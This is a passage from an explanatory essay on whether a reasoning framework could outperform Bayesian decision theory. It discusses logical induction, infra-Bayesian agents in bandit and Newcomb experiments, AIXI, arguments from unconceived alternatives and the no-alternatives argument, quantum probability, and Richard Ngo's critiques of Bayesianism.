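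All these guarantees concern the long run, and the prices could be absurd for any finite time first. No one can compute a deadline by which the price of each theorem will be close to $1. With such a deadline, a program could decide whether any statement is provable by waiting and then checking its price, and no program can decide provability for every statement. Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify a running time, because it depends heavily on details such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. They describe the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

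Logical induction fits the first of the three meanings of "superior", a better approximation to ideal Bayesian reasoning. Its prices approach coherent probabilities, and its criterion is a weaker form of the Dutch book requirement. One could argue that it does more than approximate the ideal. If no computer can be exactly coherent, computers may be better judged by a standard they can meet. The algorithm can also change a credence without any new observation of the outside world, which ordinary Bayesian updating does not allow. But the incoherence in its prices disappears in the limit, and none of these results shows an agent gaining by staying incoherent. Logical induction also has no rule for choosing actions, or even for choosing which statements to think about, so it is incomplete as a framework. It probably helps defenders of the standard framework more than their critics, because it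 makes progress toward the bounded version of Bayesian reasoning that Yudkowsky was missing.

### When the truth is not on the list

An agent that knew all of mathematics could still have the wrong hypotheses. Bayesian updating only redistributes credence among the hypotheses an agent already has. Its strongest guarantees therefore depend on realizability, the assumption that one of those hypotheses is the true description of the world. The complete class theorem similarly assumes that the true state is on the list of possible states.

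In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) consider this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, since the world is computationally far more complex than the agent. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the world also contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex as the agent.

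Updating can then mislead an agent. Suppose a machine displays heads and tails in strict alternation. An agent thinks it is watching a biased coin that lands heads either 30% or 60% of the time, and gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5. After 100 results, 50 of them heads, its credence in the 60% coin is about 0.999. It will pay 55 cents for every ticket that pays $1 on heads, and lose 5 cents per result on average. More results will make it more confident without making its predictions more accurate. Adding alternation to its hypotheses would solve this case, but the real world contains far more patterns than any agent could list.

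Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, presented infra-Bayesianism as a response to this problem in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in August 2020. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some parts of the world and leave others open. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot can use fixed probabilities to describe its own movements and the objects around it fairly well, but not the people in the house, who may react to its earlier actions in ways that are hard to predict. The robot uses a set of probability distributions for the people, without deciding how likely each one is.

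This is a form of imprecise probability, like the range of flood probabilities that engineers might use. To evaluate an action, the agent calculates its expected utility under every distribution in the set and takes the lowest figure, which is the action's **lower expectation**. For a set Ψ of distributions μ and a payoff f:

E_Ψ[f] = the minimum of E_μ[f] over all μ in Ψ

The agent then chooses the action with the highest lower expectation. The set represents what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities.

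Aryal and colleagues give the example of a slot machine with two arms. The first pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks both probabilities again before every pull. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the lowest expected payoffs, 30 cents and 40 cents, and pulls the second arm. A Bayesian agent has to pick a prior. If it considers all values in each range equally likely, it expects 50 cents and 60 cents and also pulls the second arm. But if it is convinced that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it pulls the first.

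The two approaches can also disagree when the Bayesian's prior is even-handed. If the first arm's range were 0.3 to 1, the Bayesian would expect 65 cents from it and switch, while the infra-Bayesian would stay with the second arm.

### Keeping the value of what did not happen

Agents that prepare for the worst can run into trouble when they learn something. A variation on Daniel Ellsberg's famous example shows why. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent holds a ticket that pays $1 if it is yellow. If it isn't yellow, the agent is told so and can choose a free ticket on red or black before seeing the ball.

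Planning ahead, the agent prefers to choose black, because it would then win on black or yellow, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. Choosing red would let it win on red or yellow, which could have a probability as low as 1/3. The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates by applying Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in its set, the probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and that of black is between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent abandons its plan. Such an agent might pay a penny to arrange the black ticket in advance and then another to swap it for the red one.

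Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by keeping track of the value of possibilities that have dropped out. Each member of the agent's set is an evaluator with three parts: a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. It gives a payoff f the value:

a(f) = λ × E_μ[f] + b

When the agent observes an event, each evaluator keeps only the part of μ in which the event happens and adds to b the agent's expected earnings from the part it drops. In the urn example, the agent would have earned $1 if the ball had been yellow, so the offset is the probability of yellow. Checking the two extreme cases is enough to settle the choice.

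| Contents of the urn | Offset | Value of choosing black | Value of choosing red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 red, 60 yellow | 2/3 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 |
| 30 red, 60 black | 0 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 |
| Lowest value | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The agent sticks to black, as it planned. (It would normally also rescale the evaluators so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1, but that changes nothing here.) With only one evaluator, the offset adds the same amount to every option, so it can't affect the choice, and the rule reduces to Bayesian updating.

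To stay consistent in this way, the agent has to let a prize for yellow influence its choice even when it knows that the ball isn't yellow. Infra-Bayesians accept this drawback. According to Diffractor and Vanessa, their framework leads naturally to updateless decision theory, under which an agent acts on the policy that looked best before it made any observations.

### Newcomb's problem

Choosing a whole policy in advance also matters when someone else can predict it. Joyce's example of a psychologist who pays people he expects to refuse his $1,000 is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. In the original, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very accurate predictor has put the million in the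 opaque box only if it expected the agent to take just that box.

Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions, but here it also responds to the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues cite 2021 work in which James Bell and others found that agents using a common family of learning methods may never reach the best policy in such environments.

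Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, an agent that always takes only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average, and an agent that always takes both earns 10(1 − α) + 1. With a 90% accurate predictor, the averages are $9 and $2. Taking only the opaque box is better whenever α is above 0.55, and the agent found the better policy both above and below that threshold.

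This is weaker evidence for infra-Bayesianism than it seems. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no unknown probabilities to be cautious about. An agent that maximized ordinary expected utility over whole policies would have done equally well. Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box, though Aryal and colleagues argue that it does so for the wrong reason and can fail in similar situations.

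### Whether a cautious agent can learn

One objection is that an agent that always prepares for the worst will miss good opportunities. On the two-armed slot machine, an infra-Bayesian agent stays with the second arm even if the first pays more often for a thousand pulls. That makes sense if the machine might be rigged to lure the agent to the first arm, but otherwise it wastes money.

Appel and Kosoy have a partial answer. They measure an agent's regret, which is how far its earnings fall short of the best payoff it could have guaranteed itself had it known a given hypothesis was true. Because their hypotheses can be vague, several can be true at once. For example, one hypothesis might be that an arm pays at least 30% of the time and another that it pays at least 60%, and both could be true. An agent with low regret for every true hypothesis will then earn at least about 60 cents per pull.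 It needs to be only as cautious as the most informative true hypothesis requires. In the slot machine example, the agent had only one hypothesis, so it had nothing more precise to learn.

Their main results limit how fast regret can grow. One covers a robust form of reinforcement learning with T episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

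| Result | Limit on regret | Growth with T | Growth factor after a million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work | H² × (S × A × T²)^(1/3) | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Appel and Kosoy | H × (S³ × A × T)^(1/2) | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

In both cases, average regret per episode shrinks toward zero, so the agent learns. The new limit grows faster with the number of states, so it is better only in the long run. On the same simplification, it is lower once T exceeds S⁷ × A / H⁶. With 100 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, that takes 200 million episodes.

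Appel and Kosoy also improved the upper limit on regret for a class of slot-machine problems, so that it grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypotheses instead of its square. Part of their method imitates a prediction market, as logical induction does. Like logical induction, their algorithm is not computationally efficient. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm could keep regret growing no faster than the square root of T.

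### The first working agent

In a May 2026 workshop paper, Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first proof of concept of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The paper covers only stateless problems, such as playing slot machines, in which nothing the agent does changes the situation it faces next. This excludes tasks like finding a way through a building. The agent also handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses.

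Aryal and colleagues first gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single evaluator and compared it with a Bayesian agent that had the same hypotheses, on four two-armed slot machines. The two agents got exactly the same results. On the slot machine with unknown ranges, the infra-Bayesian agent had lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian agents. However, those Bayesian agents started out certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that other priors were possible.

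The most informative test added a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, those are the only possible rewards. In a risky world, the agent also occasionally loses 1,000 when it pulls the arm that gives the reward more often. Every agent had an ordinary prior about which arm was which. The Bayesian agents also had a prior about whether the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent allowed for both kinds of world without assigning them probabilities. Some Bayesian agents were greedy, always pulling the arm that looked best. Others used Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to the agent's credence in it, and acting as if it were true.

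| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
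| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution gave it a median regret about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull there, so pulling the worse arm 100 times would produce a regret of 40.

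The comparison also depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior was. Judging by the regrets in risky worlds, each pull of the trapped arm seems to yield about 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm. If so, a Bayesian with a credence of only 5% in a risky world would avoid the arm that gives a reward more often, once it knew which one that was. The Bayesian agents' hypotheses included both kinds of world, so the experiment tested the effect of a bad prior. It didn't test the problem that originally motivated infra-Bayesianism, where the truth is missing from the agent's hypotheses.

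### Ignorance inside an ideal Bayesian

Imprecise probability also appears in a theory of ideal Bayesian agents. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a theoretical agent that considers a vast range of computable hypotheses about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and maximizes expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. Some of its hypotheses stop making predictions, and no algorithm can remove all of these, so its probabilities can add up to less than 1. For example, it might give a probability of 0.5 to the next observation being a 0 and 0.3 to its being a 1, leaving 0.2 unassigned.

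The common interpretation is that the missing 0.2 is the agent's chance of dying. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance. The agent's beliefs are then the set of all distributions that share out the missing 0.2, so the probability of a 0 lies between 0.5 and 0.7. To calculate expected utility, they use the Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1. In this setting, it equals the lowest expected utility over the whole set. If rewards can be zero but never negative, it also gives the same values as the standard theory, because the worst that could follow is no reward ever again, which is worth the same as death. In this case, AIXI was already equivalent to an agent that prepares for the worst.

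The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices when zero rewards are impossible. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything each time. Rewards count for half as much with every step. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if the missing probability represents death. If it represents ignorance, the agent assumes the lowest possible reward from then on, which is 1 per step. Wyeth and Hutter note that this raises the value of action 2. The value becomes 4/3, so the agent prefers the dangerous action, because the worst outcome it considers is no worse than always taking action 1.

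A technical advantage of the ignorance interpretation is that a program can approximate its worst-case values from below, which isn't always possible for expected utilities under the death interpretation. But Wyeth and Hutter say this does not directly improve the known results on approximating AIXI. They also concede that ignorance is not in itself a reason for pessimism.

### A wider theory or a rival

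Infra-Bayesianism is "superior" in the second sense, since it contains Bayesian reasoning as the special case with a single evaluator. Whether it is also a rival depends on what it recommends when there are several evaluators, as in the urn example. Without the yellow ticket, an infra-Bayesian agent prefers a ticket on red to one on black, because there might be no black balls, but it prefers black if it also holds the yellow ticket. A Bayesian would make the first choice only if its expected number of black balls were below 30, and the second only if that number were above 30, so no prior allows both. The choices also violate Savage's rule about irrelevant states, since the yellow ticket pays the same whichever color the agent picks. In this sense infra-Bayesianism is Bayesian-incoherent, as Yudkowsky's caveat requires.

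A rival must also help the agent do better, and so far there is little evidence that infra-Bayesianism does. It protected an agent from one very bad prior in a simple game, but the agent gave up a lot of reward in safe worlds. A Bayesian could reply that, by the complete class theorem, some suitably cautious prior would lead to an equally good overall plan for any one problem of this kind. Infra-Bayesians can answer that the agent can't learn from its evidence which prior that is, which is why they want to do without one. But they still have to decide what goes into the set. If Aryal and colleagues had left the risky worlds out of their agent's set, the agent would have had no reason to avoid the trap.

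## The case that humanity is too early to know

Nobody has proved that the standard framework is the best possible, and nobody has built a rival that clearly beats it. On the agnostic view, this is to be expected of a young subject. In his caveat on Arbital, Yudkowsky says that no current rival is competitive but declines to conclude that none could exist. Both positions are reasonable only if the lack of a rival today is weak evidence that none is possible.

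The agnostic needs grounds for doubting decision theory in particular. Humanity may not have been around long enough to be sure of anything, even arithmetic, but that is no reason to worry about decision theory more than any other subject. The history of decision theory provides some more specific grounds for doubt.

### A short record

People gambled for thousands of years before anyone worked out what a gamble is worth. In 1654, the French mathematicians Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. Suppose two players have each staked 32 coins on being the first to win three rounds, and one leads by two rounds to one. The leader takes all 64 coins if he wins the next round, but if he loses, the score is level and his fair share is 32. Pascal awarded him the average of the two, 48 coins. This is an expected value, and mathematicians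 valued gambles this way for decades.

In 1738, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published a solution to a puzzle about the rule of valuing a gamble by its average payment. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays the player 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and so on. The first toss adds 1/2 × 1 ducat to the average payment, and the second adds 1/4 × 2. Every toss adds half a ducat, so the average is infinite, but no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. Bernoulli proposed averaging the usefulness of the money instead, on the assumption that an extra ducat matters less to people who already have more.

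Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave axioms for utility in their 1944 book on game theory, and added the proof of their theorem to the second edition in 1947. Savage derived probabilities and utilities together in 1954, so the complete framework is 72 years old as of 2026. Even counting from Pascal and Fermat, people have worked on it for only 372 years, about 0.1% of the time that modern humans have existed.

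During that period, the best available rule for choosing under uncertainty changed at least once, in a way its early users had not foreseen. Expected utility replaced expected money after 84 years, and expected money is now the special case in which every coin is worth the same to its owner. Nothing has replaced expected utility since. That could mean the search is over, or that 72 years is too short a time to have found something better.

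### Unconceived alternatives

One replacement is too few to generalize from, but the philosopher Kyle Stanford draws on many from the history of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he claims that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because nobody had yet thought of a very different one that their evidence supported equally well. In mechanics, Aristotle's theory gave way to Descartes's, then to Newton's, then to today's, and each time the earlier evidence also strongly supported the later theory. Stanford concludes that our best current theories probably have unconceived alternatives too, although he agrees that current theories are better confirmed than any rivals people have produced.

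Critics reply that an individual physicist may fail to think of a rival theory that the scientific community as a whole would find. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff 2011) considers two answers to this criticism and finds both lacking. Other philosophers, such as Philip Kitcher, see no reason to give up a theory until someone produces a serious rival.

Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, gives a version of this argument that doesn't depend on the past resembling the present. A theory is highly confirmed only if the evidence would be unlikely if the theory were false. But if the theory is false, the truth may be an alternative that nobody has thought of, and that alternative might predict the evidence just as well. Anyone who trusts the theory therefore needs a reason to think they would still trust it if they knew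 all the alternatives. Similarly, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* places the main burden of proof on defenders of current theories, who need evidence that plausible unconceived alternatives are unlikely to exist.

### From physical theories to norms

Stanford's examples are theories about nature, whereas the standard framework is a set of norms backed by theorems. The French physicist Pierre Duhem drew a similar distinction between physics and geometry. If two theorems of geometry contradict each other and one is false, the other must be true. But disproving the theory that light consists of particles doesn't prove that it consists of waves, because light might be something else that nobody has imagined.

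Each theorem behind the standard framework shows only what follows from certain premises. The theorems will not turn out to be false, but an unconceived framework could reject a premise or measure success differently. In geometry, for example, Euclid's theorems still follow from his axioms, but mathematicians found other consistent geometries in the nineteenth century, and Einstein later used one of them to describe gravity. Stanford's argument is therefore weak against the theorems but stronger against the claim that their premises are the only reasonable ones. It also applies to Yudkowsky's observation that no current rival is competitive, because that observation rules out only the rivals people know about.

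The philosopher Mizrahi offers a more relevant induction, arguing that past philosophers typically failed to conceive of serious objections to their favorite theories, so present philosophers probably do too. Decision theory fits this pattern to some extent. Maurice Allais published his paradox nine years after von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, and work on how Savage's axioms permit indifference between an act and a better one was still appearing in April 2026. But an objection to a theory doesn't supply a better one, and expected utility theory has so far survived the objections to it.

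Errors in norms are also harder to notice than errors in physical theories. An experiment can contradict a physical theory's predictions, but when people's choices contradict expected utility theory, its defenders can blame the people, as Yudkowsky does with the Allais paradox. Rowbottom describes how such evidence can later be reinterpreted. In his imaginary case, archaeologists find an ancient civilization's murals and take the animals in them for ducks, because nobody has heard of rabbits. Then someone digs up a rabbit, and the murals turn out to fit a theory that was previously unthinkable. Choices that look like mistakes today might likewise look sensible under a better framework. The lack of a replacement since 1954 is therefore weaker evidence that no better theory exists than a similar period without one would be in physics.

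Rowbottom also points out that the full predictive power of Newton's mechanics remained unclear for at least a century after Newton, because many applications needed models and reformulations that nobody had yet devised. This point favors the standard framework, which may also be able to do more than anyone has shown. Logical induction, for example, showed that a program can hold reasonable credences about unproved theorems, which some people might have thought required a rival framework.

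### What an empty search shows

A failed search for alternatives can also count in a theory's favor. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that the Large Hadron Collider would find some form of the Higgs mechanism, which explains why particles have mass, because they believed nothing else could account for the data. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) worked out when this kind of confidence is justified.

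Their argument goes through the unknown number of alternatives to a theory. If there are few alternatives, scientists are more likely to search without finding one. They are also more likely to have picked the right theory in the first place. A failed search is therefore evidence that there are few alternatives, and so evidence for the theory. The proof assumes that:

- once the number of alternatives is known, the failed search reveals nothing more about whether the theory is right;
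- the number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is;
- having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely;
- having more alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be right;
- for at least two numbers of alternatives that the scientists consider possible, the smaller one makes both a failed search and a correct theory strictly more likely.

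Under these assumptions, a failed search for alternatives raises the probability that the theory fits all past and future observations. This holds even for a skeptic who suspects, but isn't certain, that there are infinitely many alternatives. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version without the independence assumption.

Not everyone accepts that this can confirm a theory. Van Basshuysen (2015) objects in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument* that the proof cannot convince an empiricist who did not already believe in confirmation without empirical tests. Tushar Menon argues that the effect is significant only with implausible prior probabilities for the number of alternatives. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the priors the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field.

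That reply helps less here because decision theory has no comparable record of success. Dawid and colleagues suggest that physicists could estimate how many alternatives a new theory has from how often similar theories passed their tests. They say their argument can in principle support a philosophical theory too, but such theories have no record of empirical testing, so nobody can use data to estimate how much support the argument gives.

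An illustrative calculation shows what the answer depends on. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, gives a formula for how confident one should be that something doesn't exist after failing to find it:

P(none exists | none found) = 1 / (1 + (1 − s) × (1/p − 1))

Here p is the credence, before the search, that no superior alternative exists, and s is the chance that people would have found one if it existed. Suppose p is 50% and, if there is an alternative, each decade of work has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance of missing it for all seven decades since Savage is then 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so s is about 52%. The formula gives a credence of about 68% that no superior alternative exists and 32% that one does.

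| Chance of finding it, per decade | Chance of seven empty decades if it exists | Credence that it exists, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 17% |
| 10% | 48% | 32% |
| 1% | 93% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 50% |

None of these rates comes from data. At 1% per decade, it would take about 730 years without a discovery to lower the credence to 32%. Counting from 1654 instead of 1954 adds three centuries of work, but few people in those centuries were looking for an alternative, because the current framework did not yet exist.

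The result depends almost entirely on how easily people could find a superior alternative, which the agnostic says we don't know. Dellsén lists four things that affect the chance of finding a rival theory: the subject matter, how willing researchers are to consider alternatives, the size and skill of the community, and how long they have been looking. Researchers have been willing to consider alternatives to expected utility theory. The subject matter is more worrying, because Dellsén expects rivals to take longer to find when they require ways of thinking that are alien to us.

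*Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) draws a related distinction between alternatives that people have merely failed to conceive and those that the limits of their evidence, methods and theories prevent them from conceiving. These limits can change. Bernoulli could not have stated the logical induction criterion, because it refers to efficiently computable traders and he had no theory of computation. If a better alternative depends on mathematics that nobody has invented, the chance of finding it may be close to zero for centuries and then rise quickly. AI systems might also find frameworks that people would miss.

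A failed search is also evidence that the problem is hard, as Dawid and colleagues point out. Suppose someone starts with 50% credence that a superior alternative exists and 50% credence that finding one is hard, with a 1% chance of success per decade, rather than easier, with a 10% chance. After seven decades without success, their credence that an alternative exists falls to 41%, and their credence that the problem is hard rises to 57%. Further decades without success then lower their credence in an alternative less than they would if the problem were known to be easy.

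The calculation also assumes that no one found a rival in those seven decades. Some supporters of infra-Bayesianism or imprecise probability might disagree. Dellsén notes that arguments of this kind assume people can reliably recognize a rival once someone has found it. In physics, people can compare the theories' predictions, but frameworks are harder to judge because people may disagree about what would make one better.

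### The precedent of quantum theory

Quantum theory shows how a calculus that seems complete can turn out to be a special case. Suppose a particle can reach either of two detectors, A and B, by either of two routes. In classical probability theory, the chance of reaching A is the sum of the chances of reaching it by each route. If each combination of route and detector has a probability of 1/4, each detector should fire half the time.

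Quantum theory instead assigns each combination an amplitude, a number that can be negative (or complex). To get a detector's probability, one adds the amplitudes of the two routes and squares the absolute value of the total. In a suitable apparatus, the amplitudes are 1/2 and 1/2 for detector A, and 1/2 and −1/2 for detector B. The particle then reaches A with probability (1/2 + 1/2)² = 1 and B with probability (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0. If the apparatus records which route the particle took, each detector again fires half the time. Experiments confirm both predictions.

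The change lies in what can count as a state. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, compare three kinds of theory:

| Theory | States of complete certainty | States of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | A fixed, finite list, such as 0 and 1 | Probabilities over the list |
| Quantum | A continuous range; for a quantum bit, the surface of a sphere | For a quantum bit, the inside of the sphere |
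| Generalized probabilistic | The extreme points of some bounded shape without dents | The rest of the shape |

Generalized probabilistic theories include the other two as special cases. Some of them go beyond quantum theory, and physicists might turn to these if quantum theory ever failed. The differences have practical consequences. A single quantum bit can generate some random sequences that a classical hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits symbols, could produce only with infinitely many states. Certain generalized theories can generate sequences that no finite quantum system can. (Riechers and colleagues also found that ordinary neural networks learn such representations.)

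In a well-known game, two players who cannot communicate each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. If both receive a 1, they win by giving different answers, and otherwise they win by giving the same answer. Classical players can win at most 75% of the time, because no fixed set of answers works for more than three of the four possible pairs of bits. Players who share entangled particles can win about 85% of the time. Some generalized theories would let players win every time.

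In all three kinds of theory, the results of any one measurement obey ordinary probability, so their probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the probabilities for the two detectors are 1 and 0 without the record of the route, and 1/2 and 1/2 with it. The Dutch book argument therefore applies to bets on the detectors as it does to bets on a coin. However, one can't always combine the results of different measurements, including those that nobody can perform together, into a single classical distribution. Bets don't require such a distribution, because a bet on a measurement that nobody made never pays out.

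The precedent therefore supports both sides. Physicists widened a basic calculus in a way that nobody in Pascal's time could have foreseen, but the part that governs bets survived. The quantum players in the game reason the same way as the others and do better because they have different equipment. A Bayesian who knew quantum theory could calculate the 85% and decide to use the particles by maximizing expected utility. Quantum theory is thus a wider theory, not the Bayesian-incoherent rival that the caveat describes. Physicists also looked for it only after surprising experiments, and decision theory has had few surprises of that kind.

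### A credence in the failure of credences

The search calculation used Bayes' theorem to estimate the chance that something is better than Bayes' theorem. This is consistent, because people can use a method to find its limits, as physicists did when they used Newton's laws to show that Mercury's orbit did not fit them. A defender of the standard framework who accepts the calculation's inputs has to accept its result, so the framework's own rules allow doubt about it. An agent that gave the existence of a superior alternative a credence of 0 would be worse off, because no evidence could raise that credence through Bayesian updating.

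The 50% credence is still odd for an ideal Bayesian, because whether a superior alternative exists is partly a mathematical question, and an ideal Bayesian is assumed to have no uncertainty about mathematics. The credence makes sense only for an agent with limited computing power, and such an agent needs something like logical induction to justify it.

The larger difficulty is what philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis, which states only that the truth is something other than the theories under consideration. To update on new evidence, a Bayesian has to estimate how likely that evidence would be if the catch-all were true. Suppose someone is 70% confident that nothing better than probability theory and decision theory exists, and gives 30% to an unknown better framework. An AI system then passes a long series of tests for coherence, which they think was 90% likely if nothing better exists.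 Their confidence that nothing better exists should rise to about 95% if the result was only 10% likely under the unknown framework, but stay at 70% if it was 90% likely. They know nothing about that framework, so they have no way to choose between 10% and 90%.

Rowbottom quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called the likelihood of evidence under the catch-all hypothesis (that every known theory is false) "utterly intractable", because estimating it would require predicting the future of science. Salmon proposed comparing only the theories that people have conceived. Rowbottom objects that being the best of the known theories has no obvious connection to being close to the truth. For the same reason, we learn little about how expected utility theory would compare with an unknown rival by showing that it beats every known one.

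Bayesian updating also doesn't cover the discovery of a new framework, since that framework was not among the agent's hypotheses. Economists who study growing awareness have proposed rules for such cases, including Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's "reverse Bayesianism," which keeps the ratios between the old credences fixed. If an agent gave two known theories 60% and 40%, and now gives a new one 20%, the old ones fall to 48% and 32%. But the rule doesn't determine how much credence the new theory should get. An agent that already had a catch-all could take the new theory's share from it, but would still have to decide how much to leave for whatever else it hasn't thought of.

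According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher W. V. Quine regarded the principles for revising beliefs, and even the laws of logic, as beliefs that people might one day revise. This makes a new framework harder to judge, because each proposed change is likely to look most rational by the principles it would introduce. A Bayesian and a user of the new framework might therefore each find their own method better, and dominance would rarely settle the matter.

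An agnostic may prefer to give a range instead of a single number. If they start with a 50% credence that a superior alternative exists, and know only that the chance of finding one lies between 0% and 10% per decade, their credence now lies between 32% and 50%. A strict Bayesian would insist on one figure. Reporting the range is more honest about how little anyone knows, but it means using imprecise probability, one of the proposed alternatives to the standard framework.

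## The case that no single framework is best

A fourth group of critics thinks that how well a way of reasoning works depends on the problem. They therefore reject the assumption, shared by people looking for a superior alternative, that one framework could be best. Most of these critics are attacking the standard framework, and only some of their objections would also apply to an unknown successor.

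### Momentum or fitness

According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He used it for a mindset in which reasoning is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in one short equation, but biologists have no such equation for fitness because it depends on an animal's whole body and its surroundings. For example, a thick coat that helps an animal in the Arctic would harm it in a desert. If reasoning is like fitness, the best framework depends on the reasoner and its surroundings, so no single framework is best in every case.

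Ngo now accepts something close to the realism he once criticized. He still rejects Bayesianism as an ideal, and the two views are consistent because a precise theory of reasoning might exist without being Bayesian. In *Against strong bayesianism*, he disputes the idea that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality that should shape how we think about less capable agents, but he does not object to Bayesian statistics.

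### True, false and nearly true

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo divides Bayesianism into five claims about ideal reasoning and matches each with an approach that rejects it.

| Claim | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Propositions are either true or false | Ngo |
| Each proposition gets a credence | Traditional epistemology, which asks only whether someone knows something |
| Credences are subjective | Frequentism, which equates probabilities with long-run frequencies |
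| Credences always obey the axioms of probability | Logical induction, whose prices obey them only in the limit |
| Credences change only by Bayes' rule | Radical probabilism, which lets an agent revise them after more thought |

Ngo himself objects that many useful statements are only roughly true. For example, the statement that the Earth is a sphere is mostly true. Combined with the exact truth that every point on a sphere's surface is the same distance from its center, it implies that the Earth has no mountains. A Bayesian who gives the first statement a credence of 0.9 and is certain of the second must give this false conclusion a credence of at least 0.9. Ngo would rather judge the spherical model as a whole, as good for astronomy but useless for choosing where to ski.

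One reader replied that vague words have several meanings, and that context determines which one a speaker intends. This seems to solve the puzzle about the sphere. If "sphere" and "the same distance" both allow an error of 1%, the conclusion is true despite the Earth's mountains. If neither allows any error, the Earth is not a sphere. Ngo admits that fuzzy logic, the usual way to formalize partial truth, isn't very useful.

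Ngo's argument about scientific discovery is stronger. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, where one bit rules out half of the possibilities. A thousand bits could single out one possibility among about 10^301. Ngo says that if every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit on how to unify quantum physics and general relativity, physicists would have solved the problem many times over. They haven't, because most of the work is in constructing a theory worth testing, and Bayesianism offers almost no help with that.

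Ngo concludes that Bayesianism covers a special case, in which people already have all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is completely true, but he has no formal theory of the general case. The most promising idea he mentions is to treat a trader's earnings in logical induction as a measure of how true its model is, although traders can also profit by outmaneuvering each other. Ngo therefore hopes for a more general theory, and his criticism doesn't show that no single framework could be best.

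### Criticism instead of credences

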